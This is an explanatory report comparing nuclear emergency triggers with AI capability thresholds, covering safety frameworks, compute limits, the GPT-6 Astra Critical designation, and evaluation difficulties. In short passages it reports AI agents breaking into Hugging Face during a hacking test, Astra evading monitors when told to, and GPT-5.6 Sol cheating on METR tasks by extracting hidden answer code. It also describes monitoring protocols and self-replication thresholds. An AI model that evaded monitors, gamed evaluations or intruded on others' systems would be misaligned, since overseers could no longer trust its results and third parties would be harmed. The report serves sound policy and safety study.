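The four classes date from 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. A relief valve on the coolant system opened, as it should have, but then failed to close. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, and operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. Cooling water poured out for more than two hours. The operators thought the system contained too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

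The water had fallen below the top of the fuel by about 6 a.m. Staff closed a backup valve at 6:22 and declared a site emergency shortly before 7. After a monitor in the containment dome registered high radiation, the station manager declared a general emergency at 7:24, nearly three and a half hours after the accident began. About half the core eventually melted. When plant staff telephoned the NRC's regional office, they reached an answering service while the duty officer was on his way to work.

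The manager followed the plant's emergency criteria, but radiation in the dome appears late in this kind of accident. The temperature above the core rises earlier. Three Mile Island had sensors there, but the plant's computer printed question marks for anything above 700°F. Later that morning technicians measured the signals by hand and found some above 2,000°F, which their superiors dismissed as faulty. Today the cladding counts as potentially lost at 700°F. That potential loss, together with a lost coolant system, would require a Site Area Emergency.

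So the remedy was partly to choose an earlier sign of trouble and partly to make sure that operators could read it and had to act on it, and neither step required a new discovery about reactors.

### Fukushima: instruments that must survive the accident

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut off its power, including to many of its instruments. Three reactor cores melted. Officials also worried about the plant's pools of used fuel, because nobody could read the water levels, and fuel in a dry pool can overheat and release radioactive material. On 16 March the chairman of the NRC told Congress that the pool at Unit 4 had no water left, although it held enough water throughout the accident. The same day, the United States advised its citizens to stay 50 miles (80 kilometres) away from the plant.

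A year later the NRC ordered every American plant to install a main and a backup gauge in each pool, with independent power supplies and a display that staff could still reach after a severe accident. The Nuclear Energy Institute then wrote three new triggers that use the gauges. The two most serious depend on a level at which water still covers the fuel but staff should no longer delay adding more. If the water falls to that level, staff declare a Site Area Emergency. If they cannot restore that level within 60 minutes, they declare a General Emergency.

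Thresholds need instruments that keep working in the conditions they are meant to detect. Before 2011, a regulator could have set a trigger at the right water level, but it would have been useless in an accident that disabled the gauge.

### Turning a dose limit into a field reading

Emergency action levels rely mainly on the state of the plant, so that people nearby can leave before a release. After a release, officials must decide which other places are too contaminated to stay in. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safety standards and inspects nuclear material, provides operational intervention levels for making that decision.

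The agency recommends evacuation or shelter if people would otherwise receive a dose of 100 millisieverts in the first seven days. A field team cannot measure that dose directly, because a meter shows only how much radiation is present at that moment, so the agency has converted the dose into a meter reading in advance. If a meter held one metre above contaminated ground reads 1,000 microsieverts per hour or more, authorities should evacuate the area immediately or put people in substantial shelter.

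A simple calculation shows that the number is about right. A person standing outside at 1,000 microsieverts per hour would reach 100 millisieverts after 100 hours, or just over four days, if the radiation stayed constant. In reality, the radiation falls as short-lived substances decay, and people spend part of the day indoors, where walls protect them. But they may also breathe in or swallow contaminated dust, and children and unborn babies are more vulnerable. The IAEA's calculation allows for such factors.

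Lower radiation levels trigger slower actions. At 100 microsieverts per hour in the first days after an accident, people should prepare to move away, but they have days to do it. At 1 microsievert per hour, they should stop eating local produce until someone has tested it.

The team in the village needs only a working meter and a card with the numbers, not the reasoning behind them, so this is a scripted trigger in the Institute of Medicine's sense. Governments can also adjust the number without changing the method. After Fukushima, for example, Japan set its evacuation level at 500 microsieverts per hour.

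### Chernobyl and the duty to warn other countries

Triggers inside a plant don't help neighbouring countries if the government keeps the accident secret. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not tell other countries. On the morning of 28 April, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Staff first suspected a leak in their own plant. Swedish officials then questioned the Soviet government, and Soviet news media reported the accident that evening.

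Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later, in September 1986, and it came into force the next month. It is triggered when an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or could cross a border in a way that could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state. The country where the accident happened must then notify the affected states "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and tell them what happened, where and when.

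The convention covers likely releases, so a government can notify its neighbours before a radioactive cloud crosses the border. But it doesn't define "significance" or "forthwith". A reactor accident that sets a 15-minute deadline for an American operator could therefore leave the US government considerable freedom over when to tell neighbouring countries.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur in nature. The amounts were too small to threaten health in the countries that measured them. Researchers traced the probable source to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied responsibility, and no government reported an accident. The government of a source country could argue that the convention did not apply, since the material that reached other countries was harmless. Numerical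 thresholds would have made it easier to settle whether the convention applied, although they could not have made anyone admit to being the source.

In both 1986 and 2017, other countries learned of the release from their own instruments. Radioactive material drifts across borders and laboratories can identify it in tiny amounts, so a government that conceals an accident can expect its neighbours to notice a large release within days.

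### How much plutonium is too much?

IAEA inspectors also check that countries are not diverting nuclear material from power plants and laboratories to make weapons. They use a capability threshold called the significant quantity, which applies regardless of whether a government wants a bomb. It is the approximate amount of material with which the possibility of making a nuclear bomb cannot be excluded. The threshold is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

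The inspectors' detection-time goals depend on how quickly a state could turn each material into the parts of a weapon:

| Material | Estimated time to make weapon parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in pure compounds, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
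| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

In the first two rows, the goal is longer than the time needed to make the parts, so inspectors could meet the goal and still discover the loss after a state had finished the parts. The goals reflect how often the agency can inspect as well as how fast a state could build a bomb, so there may be no lead time for the most dangerous material.

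Measurement is also difficult in plants that handle plutonium in bulk, as liquids and powders. Inspectors total what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they find. Small errors add up when a plant processes tonnes of material. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 1990 that, at a large reprocessing plant, about 246 kilograms of plutonium, or 30 significant quantities, would have to disappear in a year before annual accounting could reliably distinguish a diversion from measurement error. Inspectors partly make up for this with cameras, seals and more frequent checks.

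A shortfall in the records doesn't always mean theft. In 2003 Japan announced that its plant at Tokai had a shortfall of 206 kilograms of plutonium, accumulated over 25 years, which would have been enough for 25 bombs. Officials later said most of it had gone into waste, had decayed, or had never existed because the original estimates were too high, and nobody found evidence of theft.

Critics have long argued that the quantities are too high. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945 contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, less than the IAEA's threshold. The US Department of Energy has said publicly that 4 kilograms is enough for a weapon. In the 1990s Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, estimated that a skilled designer could make a small nuclear weapon with about 1 kilogram. They called for the agency to cut its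 quantities to an eighth.

Defenders of the current figures point out that the quantities allow for material lost in processing and describe what a state would need for its first weapon. An experienced designer could use less. The critics have the stronger argument on physics, since a threshold meant to show when a bomb is possible should not exceed the amount a bomb has already used. It is less clear whether a lower threshold would make anyone safer. If accounting at a large plant cannot reveal the loss of 8 kilograms, it cannot reveal the loss of 1 kilogram either, and the agency would need more inspectors and better instruments before a lower threshold had much effect there.

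Inspectors can apply a precise threshold only if they have access to what they need to measure. The IAEA estimated that in mid-June 2025 Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, containing roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Israel and the United States then bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and inspectors lost access to the material. In November 2025 the agency reported that it had been unable to verify the stock for five months, compared with its goal of one month for such material.

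### What made these triggers measurable

People who set nuclear thresholds could rely on established physics. Engineers had heated cladding in laboratories until it failed, so they knew roughly what 1,200°F would do to it. Weapons designers knew how much plutonium an explosion required, so the argument about significant quantities is over a few kilograms and a margin for losses, and both sides can do the same calculation.

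Instruments can also measure these quantities continuously, and regulators can require a plant's owner to install the instruments and keep them accurate. Operators do not have to design a new test each time the reactor changes, or worry that the fuel will behave differently during a test.

Finally, the authorities had agreed on how to get from a meter reading to a decision to move people. They estimate the dose from the reading, and then whether the health risk from that dose justifies evacuation. They agreed on these steps even though scientists still disagree about how much harm small doses do. Their thresholds differ, with the American one for evacuation starting at 10 millisieverts over four days and the IAEA's at 100 over seven. But each authority can show how it reached its number, so critics can identify the step they think is wrong. Someone evaluating an AI model can count how many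 hacking tasks it completes, but there is no accepted way to calculate from that count how much damage the model would do.

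## Which AI capabilities could serve as thresholds for emergency action?

AI developers have set capability thresholds without such a calculation. They publish them in safety frameworks, which describe dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model with those capabilities would need. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had reached the highest level in its framework, providing a real case to compare with the threshold's wording.

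OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its two levels are High, for models that significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical, for models that create a new kind of danger.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes a biological threat without human help once connected to laboratory equipment |
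| Cyberattack | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice | Finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
| AI research | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research |
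| Self-replication | No threshold | No threshold |
| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model; for weapons and cyberattack, also add safeguards against misuse before release | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

### Four candidates

In OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons counts only the help a model gives novices beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the subject. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the wording doesn't specify whether a model must help 0.01% of novices or all of them. In a country with a million novices, that could mean 100 potential weapon-makers or a million.

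Anthropic uses the label CB-1 for AI help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. Emergency planners have reason to distinguish between them, because a health ministry can stockpile vaccines and antidotes against known agents but may have nothing to use against a new one.

The cyber thresholds depend on unquantified words such as "hardened" and "many". According to the same critique, AI might make human hackers far more effective before it automates their work, so the High level could come too late. It also calls the Critical level extremely high. OpenAI judged that a model had reached that level less than a year and a half after publishing it.

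Automated AI research could produce new capabilities faster than a developer can test for them, which would shorten the lead time on every other threshold, even though the research itself harms nobody directly. OpenAI would recognise the Critical level by either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or a model that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024 (for example, four weeks instead of twenty) and keeps up that pace for several months.

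Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. A 2025 version of its policy measured this in effective training compute, which accounts for both the amount of computing and improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024, so two years of growth in one year would be roughly a thousandfold increase (35 × 35). Google DeepMind's 2025 framework instead describes a model that could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at about the same cost.

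Thresholds that require a sustained pace delay action, as the pandemic bonds' 12-week wait did. Three months at OpenAI's Critical pace would produce three new generations of models before anyone could confirm that the pace had lasted. The company would also hold the data, so governments would have to ask for it.

OpenAI's framework sets no threshold for self-replication, which it lists as a research category and describes as an AI that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire the resources to keep going. The planned response is to make it a tracked category and write a threshold, because OpenAI considered the account of how such an AI would cause severe harm too immature to do more. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a red line that Chinese and Western scientists proposed in March 2024. It rules out any AI that can replicate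 or upgrade itself unless people expressly agree and take part. This red line is easier to state than a threshold, but it has no test and no named body behind it. Self-replication is also the capability closest to loss of control, for which Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for an emergency response.

### Yellow lines and risk tiers

In July 2025 the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework that sets a yellow line and a red line for each danger. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), a yellow line gives early warning and a red line marks an unacceptable risk. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protection and oversight before going further. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on developing or releasing the model.

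One of the biological red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework pairs it with two published sets of test questions that developers can run, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. A high score shows that a model knows relevant biology, but someone still has to judge whether that knowledge lowers a barrier for a person in a laboratory.

The yellow line serves the same purpose as the arsenic triggers in Victoria. The framework has no numerical limit from which to calculate a percentage, so its designers had to choose separate signs for each line.

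The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies choose their own thresholds. Each company sorts its models into "systemic risk tiers" by measurable capabilities and must cover four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's behaviour. At least one tier must describe capabilities that current models have not reached, and the company must estimate when it will develop a model that exceeds its highest tier. Companies also run lighter tests at set points, such as after a certain amount of training or when more people get access to a model.

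Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the AI Act. The forecast may be the most useful part for an emergency planner, because a ministry that expects a dangerous capability next spring can hire staff and write procedures beforehand. The tiers are less useful because each company defines its own, so a government could not simply write "tier 3" into a national plan.

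### Training compute as a stand-in

Legislators wanted a number that did not depend on a company's judgement, and they chose training compute, the count of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For most language models, a good estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

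6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

A general-purpose model trained with nearly 4 × 10²⁵ operations exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The model is still well below the 10²⁶ operations at which California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, begins to apply.

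A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, unlike the results of a test of the finished model. Outsiders can roughly check the figure against the hardware the developer used. In a public consultation that Schuett and colleagues ran with 45 participants, many respondents praised compute thresholds because officials could calculate and enforce them.

More of them, 25, called compute an imperfect proxy for risk. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a model can now fall below a fixed threshold that an equally capable one would once have exceeded. Training data matters too, since a small model trained on virus genomes could be more dangerous than a huge one that writes advertisements. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, partly accounted for this by setting a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³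 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Training compute also doesn't reflect the capabilities a finished model can gain when its developer gives it better tools or more time to reason.

Officials can use training compute to decide which models to examine, but crossing a compute threshold would be a poor reason to declare an emergency. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations may have no capabilities that its predecessor lacked.

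On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, used OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to propose limits on how far AI may surpass people. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they want to track progress partly by a different measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower scores are better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely options.

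Unlike compute, perplexity measures the finished model directly. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that labs would struggle to compare their scores and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI calculated its published scores with its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

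### What experts thought in 2024

Experts most wanted outside checking when Schuett and colleagues surveyed them in September and October 2024. The researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford, invited 379 specialists from government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 took part. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), participants rated 98 statements about what qualities thresholds should have, who should set them, how to justify them and what companies should do after a threshold is crossed.

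On average, respondents agreed most strongly with the statement "Thresholds should be verifiable by external actors" (1.56). They disagreed most strongly with companies alone setting thresholds (−1.43), and less strongly with governments alone doing so (−0.42). They agreed only weakly with requiring numbers (0.62), and almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed.

The survey used "red line" for a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, and "capability threshold" for one that adequate safeguards can make acceptable. Respondents supported stronger action for red lines:

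| Proposed use or action | Capability threshold | Red line |
|---|---|---|
| Tell an independent public body about a crossing | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| Tell the government about a crossing | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| Decide whether to shut down a system in use | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Decide whether to pause development | 0.50 | 0.93 |

Experts thus agreed more readily on reporting that a model has crossed a capability threshold than on stopping work because of it. Respondents from companies were also much less supportive of reporting this to an independent public body (0.5, compared with 1.33 for everyone else). On average, they opposed using compute to select models for closer scrutiny, while the others supported it.

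Respondents gave these opinions two years ago, before any developer had reported a model at OpenAI's Critical level. The researchers did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that their questions may have suggested so. The statements about what should happen after a threshold is crossed concerned companies' duties, so the results provide little evidence about what a government should do.

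### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. It had come to that conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company began to act before it had proof, much as an emergency director at a nuclear plant may declare an emergency when the plant is about to cross a threshold.

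It moved work on Astra into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption of its weights. It paused any internal use of Astra that did not yet meet the new rules. It also extended automated monitoring, previously required only for certain training and tests, to everything Astra did with tools.

In the monitoring system described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Vancouver's rule for smoke alarms is similar and requires a call to the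 fire brigade if the answer on the telephone is unclear. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then suspended some of its most advanced training for two weeks, the best-known pause of that summer. Its August post mentions both the break-in and the suspicion about Astra as reasons for slowing down, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week pause to the break-in. The table of thresholds does not list such an event, and no threshold had stopped that training.

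The framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet written that standard in April 2025. By 18 August 2026, OpenAI had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements. Some training and testing of Astra continued under them, while a large share of the work remained on hold. OpenAI complied with the framework if the new requirements amounted to a Critical standard, and OpenAI itself decides whether they did. An internal group advises the company's leaders, the leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders.

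OpenAI confirmed the Critical level on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a well-defended browser and operating system. It built an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file, broke out of the browser's protective barrier and ran commands on the computer.

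Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. It limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and trained the public version to refuse harmful requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company also warned that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

Crossing the Critical threshold did not prevent the release. Critical is a capability threshold as the survey defines the term, meaning that crossing it can be acceptable if safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's earlier policy was stricter. Until April 2025, the company said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025).

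OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, reported that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. However, OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. In November, Altman and Brockman proposed basing the first industry-wide threshold on whether developers can reliably monitor a model.

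OpenAI has kept some of the new precautions. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also said it believed frontier training should happen without live internet access.

### What would make a government act

OpenAI was responsible for every action that followed the finding about Astra. The company said it would work with government agencies to test the model, but its framework gives no government the power to delay or stop a release. Crossing a company's threshold triggers only the company's own safeguards. A ministry can warn hospitals, inspect a model or restrict its use in response to the same threshold only if a law or an emergency plan adopts the threshold and gives the ministry that task.

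California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes promises such as OpenAI's instruction to halt legally binding. New York has passed a similar law. But developers still write the promises themselves, and neither law specifies what the state should do when a model becomes dangerously capable. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require safety frameworks too, along with tests for catastrophic risks.

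Anthropic has proposed letting the US government block dangerous AI models, in a draft bill that it showed to members of Congress and that Politico obtained in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

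This trigger depends on an estimate of risk, and the word "imminent" makes it much harder to meet than a capability threshold. A model could find unknown flaws in many critical systems without posing an imminent risk, if its safeguards held and nobody was trying to use it for an attack. Astra would probably not have met the condition, judging by OpenAI's own account of its safeguards.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 30 November. According to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, he wants a law forbidding companies to train or deploy more capable systems unless they meet matching safety standards. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause when such standards were not met. Amodei also suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor, a delay he compared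 to a reactor's control rod. The delay would apply without anyone having to measure whether AI research had doubled in speed. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, considers Amodei's proposals inadequate and wants to ban AI that people cannot control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. InfoCom noted that OpenAI's proposal, also of 30 November, left open how anyone would enforce its limits and what governments would do.

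### The case for and against public triggers

The main argument for using capability thresholds in public emergency plans is that they give governments more time to act. OpenAI announced its suspicion about Astra 27 days before the release, while the weights were still private and the company could still change its plans. A government whose plan was triggered by such an announcement could have used those weeks to run its own tests of the model, or to ask power companies and hospitals to fix their most exposed systems. An event trigger would not have activated the plan until someone had used the model in an attack.

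Zhang and colleagues make a similar case for China, whose emergency law divides a response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery. Tests at set intervals would serve the first two phases. They compare such measures to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than fire escapes, which limit losses once one starts.

The main argument against capability thresholds is that a dangerous capability can exist for years without an emergency. OpenAI has treated models as High for cyberattack since February 2026. A national plan tied to that level would have been active for six months by the time the company raised its suspicion about Astra, and officials would have struggled to explain what they were waiting for. A higher threshold reduces that problem, but a plan tied to the Critical level would have stayed inactive during the July break-in at Hugging Face. Astra, the first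 model that OpenAI designated Critical, took no part in it.

The objection is convincing against expensive actions. Shutting down services or restricting computing power for months because of something a model *could* do might prevent nothing. The objection is less convincing against a briefing or urgent software repairs, which would be worth doing even if no attack followed. American nuclear plants make the same distinction when they declare an Alert, which puts emergency staff on standby without evacuating residents.

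Ending such an alert would be harder for AI. A factory's water returns to a safe acidity and a reactor cools down, but a model that can break into a well-defended system keeps that ability, and rival developers may have built similar models in the meantime. Officials could end the alert once independent testers had confirmed that the safeguards worked, or once companies had repaired the flaws that the model could find. They would then need a second set of measurements to track how well the safeguards and repairs were holding up.

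## Why is it hard to measure whether an AI system has crossed a threshold?

To test whether a model has crossed a threshold, evaluators must turn the threshold's wording into an experiment that produces a number. The wording leaves some design choices open, and different choices can put the same model on either side of the threshold. The best worked example comes from biology, because researchers have run one such experiment in a real laboratory.

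### From words to a number

A plan might take effect when a model "gives a novice significant help in making a biological weapon", a condition close to OpenAI's High level. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the largest public randomised trial of this kind of help in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In summer 2025 they recruited 153 people around Boston and randomly assigned about half to use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked through five laboratory tasks with no guidance apart from safety training and a four-hour course on using AI.

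| Words in the threshold | What the researchers chose | What others might choose |
|---|---|---|
| "a novice" | An adult with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques | A biology graduate, or someone who has never studied science |
| "help" | AI and the internet, compared with the internet alone | AI compared with the tools of 2021, or with a human teacher |
| "making a biological weapon" | Five tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence | A whole project, from buying materials to a finished product |
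| "significant" | No fixed level | A 10% increase, a doubling or a tenfold increase in success |

Most of the participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They were probably more likely to succeed than random members of the public, but less likely than people with laboratory experience. A government worried about a lone attacker with no training would want to test a different group than a government worried about a small team of science graduates.

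The choice of baseline matters more each year. If testers compare a new model with everything people already have, including last year's models, each new model may add only a little help, and the total could grow for years without any model crossing the threshold. OpenAI avoids this by measuring help beyond what the tools of 2021 provided. Hong and colleagues came close to that baseline by blocking the comparison group from using AI, including the AI summaries in search results.

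The researchers could not ask participants to make a weapon, so they had them work with a type of virus used in gene therapy. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The researchers left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and they tested each task separately rather than as part of one continuous project. So someone who passed every task might still be unable to complete a real project alone.

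Even "producing the virus" required a cutoff for how much virus counted as success. After the laboratory work ended, but before they knew which participants had used AI, the researchers lowered that cutoff to a fifth of the original amount.

Hong and colleagues note that the field has no consensus on how much help to a novice is meaningful, so it is unclear when help counts as "significant". They chose the size of their trial by assuming that about 19% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it.

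### What the biology trial can and cannot settle

Far fewer people succeeded than anyone had predicted. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person in groups of this size could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better in other ways. About 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also completed each of 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

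Because so few people finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. That range runs from AI making novices about a quarter less likely to succeed to making them more than two and a half times as likely.

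For the three core tasks together, novices with AI were an estimated 1.32 times as likely to succeed as novices with the internet alone, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 in every 1,000 novices could complete those tasks with the internet alone, about 87 could do so with AI, but the number might be as low as 45 or as high as 155. A government that defined a "significant" increase as a doubling could not tell from this result whether the models had crossed its threshold.

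The main result is weak evidence that the models were harmless, because so few people succeeded without AI that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Slightly fewer people finished with AI than without it, so the result isn't evidence that the models were dangerous either.

The trial is an even poorer guide to later models. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived partway through. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, which better models might get right. The participants were also inexperienced at using AI. Four in ten of those given AI never uploaded a picture for it to examine, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

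The researchers published the trial's results about six months after the last laboratory session, whereas OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing its suspicion. A trigger therefore cannot depend on a new trial of every model. Such trials are still useful for checking cheaper tests. This one suggests that high scores on written biology questions overstate how much a model helps a beginner in the laboratory. LAB-Bench, one of the question sets in the Shanghai framework, consists of such written questions.

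In practice, developers often compare a new model with an older one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. In July, Anthropic had compared Claude Opus 5 with Mythos 5 in much the same way.

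Comparing a new model with an earlier one is quick, and it works when the two are similar. But each comparison carries over any error in the previous one, and a series of modest improvements could take a model past a threshold without any single comparison revealing it.

### One model, several scores

A fixed set of questions avoids the need to recruit people, but the score still depends on how testers set up the test. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a collection of simple puzzle games without instructions. The games don't test dangerous capabilities, but they show how much a score can depend on the harness, which is the software that shows the model the state of the game, passes on the model's moves and determines how much of its earlier work it can see.

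ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% in a harness that also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarised long histories. The higher score cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the lower one. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness.

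News outlets then compared numbers from different tests. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's earlier coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's figure came from the standard harness. An official who relied on that comparison would have greatly overestimated the difference between the two models.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores because they have different uses. Comparing companies' models requires the same harness for all of them. For an emergency plan, the higher score usually matters more, since anyone who wants to misuse a model will look for the set-up that works best.

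A test shows only what a model can do under the best set-up testers have found so far. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was puzzled by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had built itself. Staff read through the attempts and found that the harness was discarding the model's reasoning after every move and dropping old moves once the record grew too long. Changing two settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. A low score alone doesn't show whether a model lacks an ability or whether the ability is under-elicited, meaning that testers haven't yet found how to bring it out.

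The rules for marking a test can matter even more than the harness. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

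| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 roughly level with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest at nearly seven working weeks. If a government had set a threshold of one 40-hour week, GPT-5.6 would have been below it under METR's usual rule and above it under either alternative.

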